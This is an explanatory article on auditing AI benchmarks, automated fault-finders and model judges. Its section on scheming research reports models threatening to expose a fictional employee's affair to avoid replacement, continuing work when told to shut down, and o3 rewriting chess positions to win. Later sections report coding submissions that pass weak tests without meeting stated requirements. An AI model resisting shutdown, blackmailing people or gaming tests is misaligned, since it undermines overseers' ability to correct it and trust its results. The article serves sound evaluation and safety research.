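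In difficult subjects, the time needed for checking is a further obstacle. A second mathematician might need several days to confirm a FrontierMath answer independently. Reading the author's derivation and looking for mistakes is much quicker, but a reader who follows an argument step by step can easily accept a wrong step. Adding more experts doesn't solve this if each of them checks little. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, involved more than 1,000 specialists and $500,000 in prizes. Gabor reports that researchers at FutureHouse later judged about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

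### Faults that only appear in a run

A patient reader could have found most of the faults above. Other faults depend on how the code interacts with a particular machine or service, so reviewers can reliably find them only by running the evaluation. For instance, some SWE-bench tests pass or fail depending on the operating system or Python version. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of a laboratory that runs all 500.

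The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its first large runs of the benchmark revealed several faults in the Harbor framework it was using, which it helped to repair. Outside services can also interfere with evaluations. In Gabor's audit, a Terminal-Bench 2 task that mentions "stealing" the weights of a neural network set off OpenAI's content filter, so the model never got to work on it.

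The simplest run is to submit the reference solution and see whether it passes. This catches broken installations and tests that reject everything. It can't catch tests that are too strict, because the reference solution uses the names and wording that the tests look for. A correct solution by somebody who has never seen the reference is much better at exposing these. Capable models now produce such solutions in large numbers, which is why both of OpenAI's audits used failed attempts to decide where to look. To check for tests that are too weak, a reviewer needs a deliberately incomplete solution.

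### When the code works and the measure does not

Even if reviewers repaired every fault described so far, an evaluation might not support the conclusions drawn from it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this criticism of research on AI scheming, where a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want.

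Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language, but Herb Terrace, the psychologist behind the project, analysed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies similarly rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as evidence, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. They add that not every criticism applies to every study.

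Their clearest example concerns studies in which a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to complete as many problems as possible and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, the researchers may report that it tried to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a comparison in which a model must recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. A model that wavers between desserts is doing formally the same thing, and nobody would consider it dangerous. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell whether the model was resisting shutdown or was just confused about what the user wanted.

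An auditor could read every line of the shutdown evaluation without finding a bug. The prompts load properly, the scorer correctly detects whether the model blocked the command, and the percentages are accurate. Changing the code won't help; the researchers need to either run another experiment with a harmless version of the conflict or make a more modest claim.

The case is less clear-cut for a study of whether models cheat at chess, which counted unexpected moves as hacks on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept the conclusion for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, but they point out that an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Removing unexpected moves from the scorer's definition of a hack could improve the measure, but somebody first has to notice that including them is unjustified.

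Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects replies from several researchers whose work was criticized. Aengus Lynch was the lead author of an Anthropic study in which models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being replaced. He says his team deliberately closed off the harmless options to show people what the risk looks like, but the model could always have accepted its replacement. His co-author Evan Hubinger adds that they prominently described the scenario as a stress test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, objects to being grouped with weaker work, since the institute's researchers themselves credited his study with a strong control condition.

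The two sides are partly defending different claims. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne distinguishes what a model can do (its capability) from how likely it is to do it (its propensity). One well-documented case of blackmail shows that a model is capable of it, but not how often it would happen in normal use. People dividing limited money and staff among many risks need to know that frequency. Mayne thinks frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but he warns that exaggerated results may damage the field's credibility and make it harder to tell whether the problem is getting better.

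Mayne has worked with researchers from the institute, so he isn't a neutral judge. According to Transformer, their joint review of 445 evaluations in many fields found that papers often left concepts undefined and claimed more than their evidence supported.

The researchers' reply seems right for studies that claim only that a behaviour is possible. It doesn't justify citing a study as evidence of a motive or a rate, as journalists and politicians did with the blackmail result. Whether the code is a valid test therefore depends on which claim people use it to support, and a reviewer who has only the repository can't know which claim that will be.

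## How well do automated auditors find faults in evaluation suites?

Expert review is too slow for most evaluations. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions. Several research teams have therefore written programs that look for faults. Some programs examine the pattern of right and wrong answers, others examine the files that make up a task, and others run new tests on models' answers.

Precision and recall measure how well an automated auditor finds faults. Precision is the share of its flags that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it flags. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because experts can check a sample of the flags. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it requires a complete list of the faults, which is what the auditor is meant to produce.

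### Questions that good models get wrong

The method of Truong and colleagues starts from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score. This makes sense only if the average captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability. Two models with the same total must then be equally able, whichever questions they got right, so all the questions must measure one ability. Under these conditions the answers follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty z:

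1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

This probability rises with ability on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right, and a question that breaks this pattern is suspect. In the constructed example below, five models answer five questions, and 1 means a right answer.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
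| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.72 | |

The two models that do best on the first four questions fail Q5, and the others pass it. Perhaps its answer key is wrong, or perhaps, like the AIR-Bench prompt about the "bird", it rewards models that misunderstand it. Truong and colleagues calculate three statistics for each question:

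- **Item-total correlation** is the figure in the last row, the correlation between results on the question and models' total scores.
- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the question with each of the others. It assumes that a right answer means a hidden, normally distributed score has passed a threshold, estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two questions go together, and averages this over all the pairs.
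- **Item scalability** adds up the question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the variation that chance would produce.

None of the three should be negative for a valid question. The researchers rank the questions from most to least suspicious and give the top of the list to experts. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, if many models have already answered them.

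For the expert review, the team used the average tetrachoric correlation alone to choose 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals examined the medical questions, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors examined its prompts. Precision was highest on one benchmark, where 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real faults. For comparison, 30% of GSM8K's first 100 questions were faulty, and at that rate 50 randomly chosen questions might include 15 faulty ones.

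The method cannot distinguish an unfair question that every model fails from a very hard one, because a question with no variation in its scores cannot correlate with the others. If a strict scorer affects most of a benchmark, the faulty questions correlate with each other and a sound one may look like the exception. The researchers acknowledge that the statistics can also flag a valid question that measures a different skill from the rest. They recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark rarely has.

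They also tried OpenAI's o1 as a first reviewer. They gave it each of the first 100 GSM8K questions with the answer key and several models' answers, and asked it to judge whether the question was valid. The team reports a precision of 98%. This can't be quite right, because with only about 30 invalid questions, a single false alarm would bring precision below 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly, which would still be impressive.

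### Comparing the parts of a task

BenchGuard needs no answers from models. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, describe it as a single structured prompt, accompanied by some simple automatic checks. The prompt gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the scorer and the environment's configuration, and tells it to do the following:

1. Work out from the instruction what output the task requires.
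2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instruction.
3. Trace the scorer, and check that it tests what the instruction requests and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing information that a solver could not discover while working.
5. Check the environment for wrong file paths, missing software and similar problems.
6. Merge duplicates, then report each fault with the relevant lines of code, a severity and a confidence level.

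One fault was in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. One task requires a list of drugs, one per line, in SMILES, a text notation for molecules in which ethanol is `CCO`. But the scorer checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a model can pass only by ignoring the instruction. Neither the instruction nor the scorer looks wrong by itself, and the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks without noticing the mismatch.

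Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, using a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads a benchmark's code, data and paper, and writes a program that sorts each task's files into a common layout. Another agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in most of the study, searches the files, runs commands and reports faults in the instruction, the environment or the scoring. For each fault, it cites a supporting file and suggests a repair.

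The agent judges severity by imagining five experienced developers who see only the task's prompt. If most of them could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept, the task is sound. A fault is minor if they would have to search for missing information, and major if no amount of expertise could supply it. A clear but very hard task counts as sound. Without this rule, an auditor might report a task as faulty because it couldn't solve it.

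The tool has two modes. In static mode, the agent reads only the task's files. In transcript mode, it also reads recordings of models attempting the task, along with the test results. The static audit flagged major faults in 25.7% of tasks (8,819 of 34,285, drawn from 168 benchmarks) and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share of tasks with major flags was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%). A model raised all of these flags, and they are not confirmed faults.

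The safety figure combines 22 very different benchmarks. The audit flagged major faults in 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval and 8 of 110 from OS-Harm, but in 176 of 200 from SeCodePLT, which tests whether models write secure code. Three benchmarks with extremely high rates don't test a model's safety. BenchmarkCards documents other benchmarks, BenchRisk rates their weaknesses, and PrefCleanBench compares ways of cleaning training data. Wang and colleagues had meant to exclude benchmarks about evaluation methods. Without these three, the safety figure falls to 36.8%, still well above average.

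It may stay high for two reasons. Many safety tasks have open-ended answers, and the researchers attribute much of the problem to unreliable model judges and incomplete scoring rules. The severity scale also fits some of these tasks poorly. A prompt that asks for help with a crime has no solution for five developers to produce, so the agent has to decide what a fair task would look like.

### Testing the answers that passed

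BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit examine whether a task is fair. TestJack, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *TESTJACK*, examines whether a submission that passed a coding task really met the requirements. An agent running on GPT-5.5 does most of the work:

1. It sets up three copies of the software project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. If an official test passes on the untouched copy, it proves nothing about the submission.
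2. It splits the instruction into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
3. It looks through the submission for suspicious code, such as parts that the official tests never run or expected answers written directly into the program.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test, which must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission.
5. A reviewer agent compares each new test with the instruction and rejects any that checks behaviour the instruction doesn't request. If at least one test survives, TestJack counts the submission as refuted.

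For example, one SWE-bench Pro task is to make Navidrome, a music-streaming program, record the image files belonging to each album. The task explicitly requires a new database column for them, but the one official test checks only that a folder scan finds a file called `cover.jpg`. A submission by GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test without creating the column, so the program had nowhere to store what it found. TestJack wrote a test that runs the program's database upgrade and checks for the column. The reference solution passes this test, and the submission fails it.

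Yao and colleagues audited every passing run from five coding benchmarks and refuted about a third of those passes, lowering the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 51.4% | 36.4% |
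| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations, and TestJack refuted only 19% of passing runs on the other four benchmarks combined. The headline figure therefore describes DeepSWE more than coding benchmarks in general. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising, because its tasks and tests were written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests. OpenAI recommends writing tasks specifically for a benchmark, which may help with unfair tests, but a long task can evidently still have many requirements that nobody tests.

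### How many flags are right, and how many faults go unnoticed

A finding is a strict match if it identifies the same underlying fault as a human reviewer, and a partial match if it points to the right area without identifying the exact fault. The table uses strict matches for BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit.

| Auditor | Known faults found | Flags that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of Truong and colleagues | No single statistic found all 88 questions already marked invalid in GSM8K | Up to 84% of 50 |
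| BenchGuard with its best single model | 13 of 24 expert corrections | 39% matched an expert correction |
| BenchGuard with five models | 20 of 24 expert corrections | No figure |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static | No direct figure | 73% of 56 major findings |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, transcript | 14 of 21 faults that maintainers fixed | 92% of 25 major findings |
| TestJack | No direct figure | 49% agreement between a cheaper version and the full audit |

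The 73% comes from reviewers whom Wang and colleagues organised themselves. If it applied to every flagged task, about 19% of the 34,285 tasks would have a confirmed major fault. But it is based on only 56 findings, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and all of the findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks. The researchers drew their group of prominent benchmarks from the capability tables in five model-release reports, so it probably contained few or no safety benchmarks. The 73% is therefore very weak evidence about the 42.2% for safety. Having people who build safety tests check even 50 safety findings would be valuable and take little effort.

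The best evidence on recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2. Its maintainers prepared a set of repairs without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues divided the substantial ones into 21 faults. The transcript audit, which used Claude Opus 4.6 here, found 14 of these faults by the strict standard, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that the repairs didn't cover. A manual check of the major findings on seven of those tasks confirmed nearly three-quarters of the findings.

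Static mode probably misses many more. It flagged major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty tasks in the part they examined. Even if all 21 flags were correct and on OpenAI's list, the static audit would have found only about a quarter of those 82. On SWE-bench Pro it flagged 85 tasks, while OpenAI judged 200 or more broken. The two reviews did not use identical standards for a serious fault, and OpenAI's reviewers had models' failed attempts to guide them. Still, the comparison suggests that the overall 25.7% should not be read as an upper limit on faulty tasks, because the audit missed some faults as well as flagging some tasks wrongly.

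Similarly, on the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited with the tool in both static and transcript mode, the static audits caught on average only 53% of the major issues that the transcript audits found. Transcripts reveal faults such as missing software or a test that fails for reasons unrelated to the answer. Reading the files alone can reveal others, such as a test suite that exposes the answers.

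BenchGuard's results show that higher recall requires more human review. Experts made the 24 corrections in the table when they revised 17 of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Tu and colleagues found 20 of them by combining the output of five models, which produced 383 findings, or nearly eight per task. Requiring at least three models to agree would have reduced the number of findings but caught only 11 of the corrections. The models cost less than $15 for all 50 tasks, so the main burden is sorting the output. The researchers took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no expert correction. Most were warnings or minor suggestions, but 24 looked like strong candidates, which fell into five groups of related problems.

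One of the unmatched findings was a fault that the experts seem to have missed. The instruction asks for all significantly altered genes, but the reference program silently removes two samples before the analysis. All five models reported this, but none flagged the ambiguous term "frequency ratio" in another task. Overall, the models seem good at spotting contradictions between files and worse at identifying which scientific terms need explaining.

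These recall figures are less independent than they look. Tu and colleagues also report that their best single model found 10 of 12 confirmed faults in ScienceAgentBench, but BenchGuard had originally found those 12, so the figure measures how many of the system's findings one model repeats. The BIXBench corrections are better evidence because experts made them separately. However, the biotechnology company Phylo published the corrected set, and four of BenchGuard's six authors list Phylo as an affiliation.

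None of these studies tested the review that Claude carries out for the Inspect Evals register. The closest comparison is BenchGuard's search for mismatches, in which one model found between half and five-sixths of the known faults. Checking that a title matches the code is easier than that search, but it becomes harder when a determined attacker hides harmful code, a case none of the four studies covers.

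Nobody has yet compared TestJack's refutations in the table with a large set of human verdicts. The 49% comes from comparing two versions of the tool. The cheaper version audits up to three randomly chosen submissions per task, then runs every test it creates on all the other submissions. It recovered 72% of the full audit's refutations for about 15% of the cost, but it also refuted many runs that the full audit had accepted. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

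It would also help to know how often human programmers' solutions fail the same search. TestJack looks for any broken requirement, however small, and the reference solution can't serve as a human baseline because every test must pass on it. If independent human solutions failed 20% of the time, a model's refutation rate of 34% would look far less alarming. The 33.2% is the share of all runs in which an intensive search found no violation, and passing such a search is a stricter standard than most working software has to meet.

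### What if the reference solution is wrong?

TestJack assumes that the official tests check only what the instruction requires and that the reference solution does all of it. Yao and colleagues state this assumption and list the ways it can fail. The table adds the likely effect of each failure on the corrected score, including the effect of a vague instruction.

| Problem with the task | What happens | Corrected score |
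|---|---|---|
| The official tests demand something the instruction omits | A good submission fails, and TestJack never examines it | Too low |
| The reference solution breaks a stated requirement | TestJack discards a valid test because the reference fails it | Too high |
| The instruction allows two readings and the reference follows one | TestJack may refute a submission that follows the other | Too low |

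The second row is a real possibility, since four of the 12 confirmed ScienceAgentBench faults were in the reference solution, including one that calculated the wrong statistic. Similarly, a Terminal-Bench 2 reference solution accepts internet addresses with extra zeros, contrary to the task's instructions. If TestJack audited a submission with the same flaw, it could write a valid test for such addresses, but the reference would fail it, so TestJack would discard the test and pass the submission. Faulty references therefore tend to make TestJack miss bad submissions rather than reject good ones. Nobody has measured how common faulty references are in TestJack's five benchmarks, where many references are merged patches from real projects and may be better than scientific scripts.

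Vague instructions put good submissions at greater risk. One DeepSWE task adds a setting that reports whether a text window is "following the end" of its contents. This could mean that the window is currently at the end, or that it will also scroll automatically when new text arrives. The reference follows the second reading. All 30 submissions that the researchers examined followed the first, and all failed TestJack's new test. The instruction was probably unclear.

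In such cases, if the instruction states a requirement outright, TestJack counts every submission that breaks it as refuted. If the requirement is only implied and more than half of the tested models skip it, TestJack classifies the instruction as unclear and does not count the submissions as refuted. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an unclear instruction.

The rule is reasonable, but it treats the tested models as independent readers, which they aren't. They may all skip a requirement because their training rewarded them only for what tests checked. In that case, TestJack excuses a bad habit more readily as more models share it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that widely skipped requirements can still be clear. They ran only GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so the rule relies on a single model's behavior for those two suites.

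### Why corrections can point in opposite directions

Auto Benchmark Audit usually makes models look better, while TestJack can only make them look worse, because the two correct different mistakes.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Ten of the tasks have unfair tests, and the model fails nine of those. An auditor who removes the ten unfair tasks raises the score to 59 out of 90, or 66%. A second auditor keeps all 100 tasks but finds that 12 of the 59 passes on fair tasks broke a stated requirement, which lowers the score to 48%. Making both corrections gives 47 out of 90, or 52%. The original 60% was therefore too high, but a reader who saw only the first audit would think it was too low.

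Published corrections to SWE-bench Verified have moved scores in both directions. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9%. When Yao and colleagues audited passing runs, the success rate fell by about six percentage points. We can't subtract one from the other because the two teams used different models and runs. TestJack's 33.2% isn't the models' true success rate, because it corrects false passes but not unfair failures.

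Removing tasks can also inflate models' scores. An auditor that reads transcripts of failed attempts may be more likely to find fault with tasks that models fail, and removing those tasks raises the average score even if the tasks were sound. Wang and colleagues tested statistically whether failures were driving the extra findings in transcript mode. Repairing a task is safer than removing it, because the model still has to attempt the repaired version and may fail. Tu and colleagues note that scores on a corrected ScienceAgentBench rose or fell depending on the model and how researchers ran it.

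Unfair tests penalise models that solve problems in unusual ways, and weak tests reward models that do the minimum. Two models with the same published score could therefore have very different scores after both corrections.

### Models that audit tests for models

Language models do much of the auditing in all of these tools except the basic statistical method, which still depends on models' answers. This is somewhat circular, because people use benchmarks to avoid taking a model's ability on trust, and here they are trusting a model to judge the benchmark.

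The most practical worry is that models share blind spots. GPT-5.5 wrote TestJack's tests, and every run it audited on the two SWE-bench sets came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company. If both models overlook the same kind of requirement, TestJack will miss the violation. The statistical method has a similar weakness, because a question on which all the models make the same mistake won't stand out. Truong and colleagues concede that models with similar training data can hide subtle faults, so they recommend including models from many organisations.

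BenchGuard provides some direct evidence that the choice of auditor matters. BIXBench uses model judges for part of its scoring, and some findings concerned judges that accept only one way of solving a problem. Of the five auditor models, GPT-5.4 reported seven such cases and the other four, from Google and Anthropic, reported none.

Circularity also affects the measurements, because Tu and colleagues used a language model to judge which of BenchGuard's findings matched an expert's correction, and Wang and colleagues used the same judge for part of their comparison. If the judge accepted matches too readily, the reported recall would be too high. Tu's team checked every exact BIXBench match by hand and found no mistakes, so this concern seems minor for their main result.

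Tu and colleagues respond to the general worry by treating the output as a list of leads for experts, and they say that the tool's confidence levels are not reliable probabilities. This answers the objection as long as experts check the leads, which gets harder with hundreds of findings. Wang and colleagues instead give most weight to cases in which practitioners acted without seeing the audit, such as the Terminal-Bench 2 repairs. These cases are strong evidence, but they cover only a few of the 168 benchmarks.

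Yao and colleagues have the best reply for individual verdicts. Every refutation in the full audit comes with a test that anyone can run on the submission and the reference solution, so nobody has to trust GPT-5.5's account of what the program does. But the test doesn't show whether the instruction required that behaviour. A model judges that too, and this judgement is the most open to dispute, as the text-window task shows. A sceptical reader therefore has to compare the test with the instruction, which takes minutes for one submission and weeks for 1,545.

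Automated auditors are also less reliable at checking answer keys on hard benchmarks. A model can check a grade-school answer key because it can solve the problems, and Truong and colleagues expect model reviewers to find wrong keys most effectively on benchmarks that leading models have already mastered. On harder benchmarks, when the model's answer differs from the key, either may be wrong. A model's judgment of the key is therefore least useful on the evaluations that matter most for judging new capabilities, although the model can still detect that the instructions specify SMILES strings while the scorer checks for names.

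A team could measure an auditor's recall without relying on another model's opinion by planting faults in tasks that experts have checked carefully. It could change the answer key in some tasks, delete a necessary sentence from the instruction in others, and leave the rest untouched. The share of planted faults that the auditor finds would estimate its recall, and its flags on the untouched tasks would show how often it raises false alarms. Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the recall estimate would probably be too high, but an auditor that missed half of the planted faults would not be ready to work alone.

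## What can a code review establish when a model does the grading?

Many evaluations use a trained model to help decide the score. As with the SimpleQA judge, a reviewer can read the instructions this model receives but cannot see from the code what errors it makes.

### Where learned components enter

The most familiar learned component is the model judge. Safety evaluations often use a safety classifier instead, which is a model trained only to label text as harmful or harmless. An auditor has to ask the same questions about both.

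A model may also play a person, as in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a model simulates the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates on the retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents also looked worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones with simulated customers than with real participants in four countries. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests one reason. On the same 165 tasks, its 31 simulated users volunteered more information at the start than its 451 human participants did, and objected less when a conversation went wrong. A reviewer could hardly have predicted these differences from the simulated customer's instructions.

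Some evaluations grade models partly on tests the models wrote themselves. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gives coding agents 199 tasks that extend or reorganise a numerical software framework. A run passes if every test succeeds, including any that the agent wrote for its own new feature. Yan and Kjolstad acknowledge that a pass doesn't prove the feature is complete, and they checked separately for empty or weakened tests. But agents are still graded on partly different tests, so an agent that writes a demanding test may fail with code that would have passed a less careful agent's test.

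### What a reader can check in a judge

| Part of the judge | What the code shows | What only measurement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The wording, and whether the judge sees the answer key | How the judge applies the wording |
| Parsing | The pattern that extracts the verdict | How often a reply doesn't fit the pattern |
| Threshold | The score above which an answer counts as harmful | How many harmful answers fall below it |
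| Fallback | The verdict that the program records after an error | How often errors occur, and on which answers |
| Voting | How the program combines several verdicts | Whether the votes share the same mistakes |

A reviewer can easily overlook the fallback, which is the verdict the code records when it can't parse the judge's output. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two judges debated which of two answers was better. If the program couldn't parse a first-round verdict, it recorded answer A as the winner. Some pairs of judges were about 30 percentage points more accurate after the debate than in the first round. But the program hadn't logged the parsing failures, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

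Fallbacks matter especially in safety evaluations, because the service that hosts the judge may refuse to process harmful text. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the tested system, a content filter stopped the judge from scoring three answers on one dataset, and the program reused those answers' earlier scores. A safety evaluation that recorded "harmless" whenever a filter blocked the judge would give full marks to some of the worst answers. A reviewer would find that rule in the code, but would have to run the evaluation to learn how often it applies.

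The Inspect Evals checklist for new evaluations similarly separates the validity report from the items that a coding agent can check by reading the repository.

### The error formula

Suppose a judge labels answers as harmful or harmless, and let p be the share that are truly harmful. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its specificity, c, is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. The rate it reports combines the harmful answers it catches with the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

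observed rate = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

If a judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.95 reads 1,000 answers and reports that 12% are harmful, we can solve for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

About 82 answers are therefore harmful. The judge caught 74 of them and raised 46 false alarms among the other 918, which makes 120.

Suppose a new judge has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.90. It flags the same number of harmful answers, wrongly flags 92 harmless ones, and reports a harm rate of 16.6%. The harm rate appears to have risen by more than a third, although nobody changed the tested model, its answers or the scoring code.

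Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.95, the measured rate of harmful answers is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The judge's errors also shrink every difference between two models by 15%, because they multiply it by s + c − 1, which is 0.85 here.

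Auditors have to estimate s and c from answers that people have labelled. If 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers gave the estimates above, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, using Lee and colleagues' formula, would be about 2% to 13%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because harmless answers are so common. Labelling 180 harmless and 20 harmful answers would narrow the interval to about 4% to 13% with the same total number of labels. Few published safety scores include such an interval, and two models with reported rates of 10% and 14% may well be equally safe.

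*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, publishes the counts that an auditor needs. Human annotators and a model judge labelled the same 500 responses:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **Human: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 91% of the responses. It correctly labeled 183 of the 186 unsafe responses (98% sensitivity) but only 271 of the 314 safe ones (86% specificity). As a result, it labeled 45% of the sample unsafe, compared with 37% for the humans. At the same error rates, it would label about 18% of responses unsafe for a model whose true rate is 5%.

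*SARSteer* concludes that its judge overstates risk and that the method's true benefit is, if anything, larger than measured. This follows if the method doesn't change the judge's error rates. But the method changes how a model refuses, so the judge may wrongly flag the new refusals as risky more or less often than the old ones.

### Why a judge may treat two models differently

A judge's verdict depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. *SARSteer* traces its judge's false alarms to answers that mention a sensitive topic but are safe. Such a judge's specificity may therefore be lower for a model that refuses with three paragraphs about the dangers of explosives than for one that refuses in a single sentence, even if both models are equally safe.

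Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose two models each give 8.2% harmful answers, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The judge labels 12% of the first model's answers and 16.6% of the second's as harmful. If an auditor measures the judge's error rates on the first model and uses them to correct both results, the corrected rates are 8.2% and 13.6%. The correction widens the gap from 4.6 to 5.4 percentage points, even though the models' true rates are equal.

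*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. It measures a judge's quality as s + c − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In mathematics, where the judges did better, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but one judge's raw scores put the less accurate model 4.6 points ahead.

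The remedy is to label answers from each tested model, which multiplies the labelling work. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for learning more from those labels. It uses a regression that predicts each score from who graded the answer, which model wrote it, and the interaction between the two. The interaction term shows whether a judge favours a particular model, possibly itself, more than a human grader does. An auditor can add answer length to the regression to check whether the judge favours long answers. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so its examples are not evidence about any real judge.

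### What audits of safety judges have found

Scoring faults made up 51% of the issues that Wang and colleagues' automated audit flagged in safety benchmarks, so the judges deserve particular attention. Several studies have compared safety judges with people, with widely differing results.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic study, tested four judges against 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four open models, mostly responding to prompts designed to get past their safeguards. The judges averaged 53% or 57% accuracy (the paper gives both figures), and many performed close to chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Accuracy also varied by topic and by tested model. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and up to 58% on another's.

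The choice of sample explains part of this result. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The four judges would probably agree with people much more often on a complete set of answers. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier. Accuracy on the flagged answers still matters, because a published harm rate is a count of flagged answers.

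The sample can't reveal harmful answers that the first judge missed. The paper corrects published rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that were right, which can only lower them. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because the paper describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the dataset when they are 22% of it.

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction. Eight judges sorted the same responses, 900 from each of two models, into refusals, evasions, compliance with the harmful request, and gibberish. The table shows how often each judge reported compliance, with estimates from human annotators in the last row.

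| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B's responses | Gemma-3-12B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| Human annotators | 27.1% | 28.2% |

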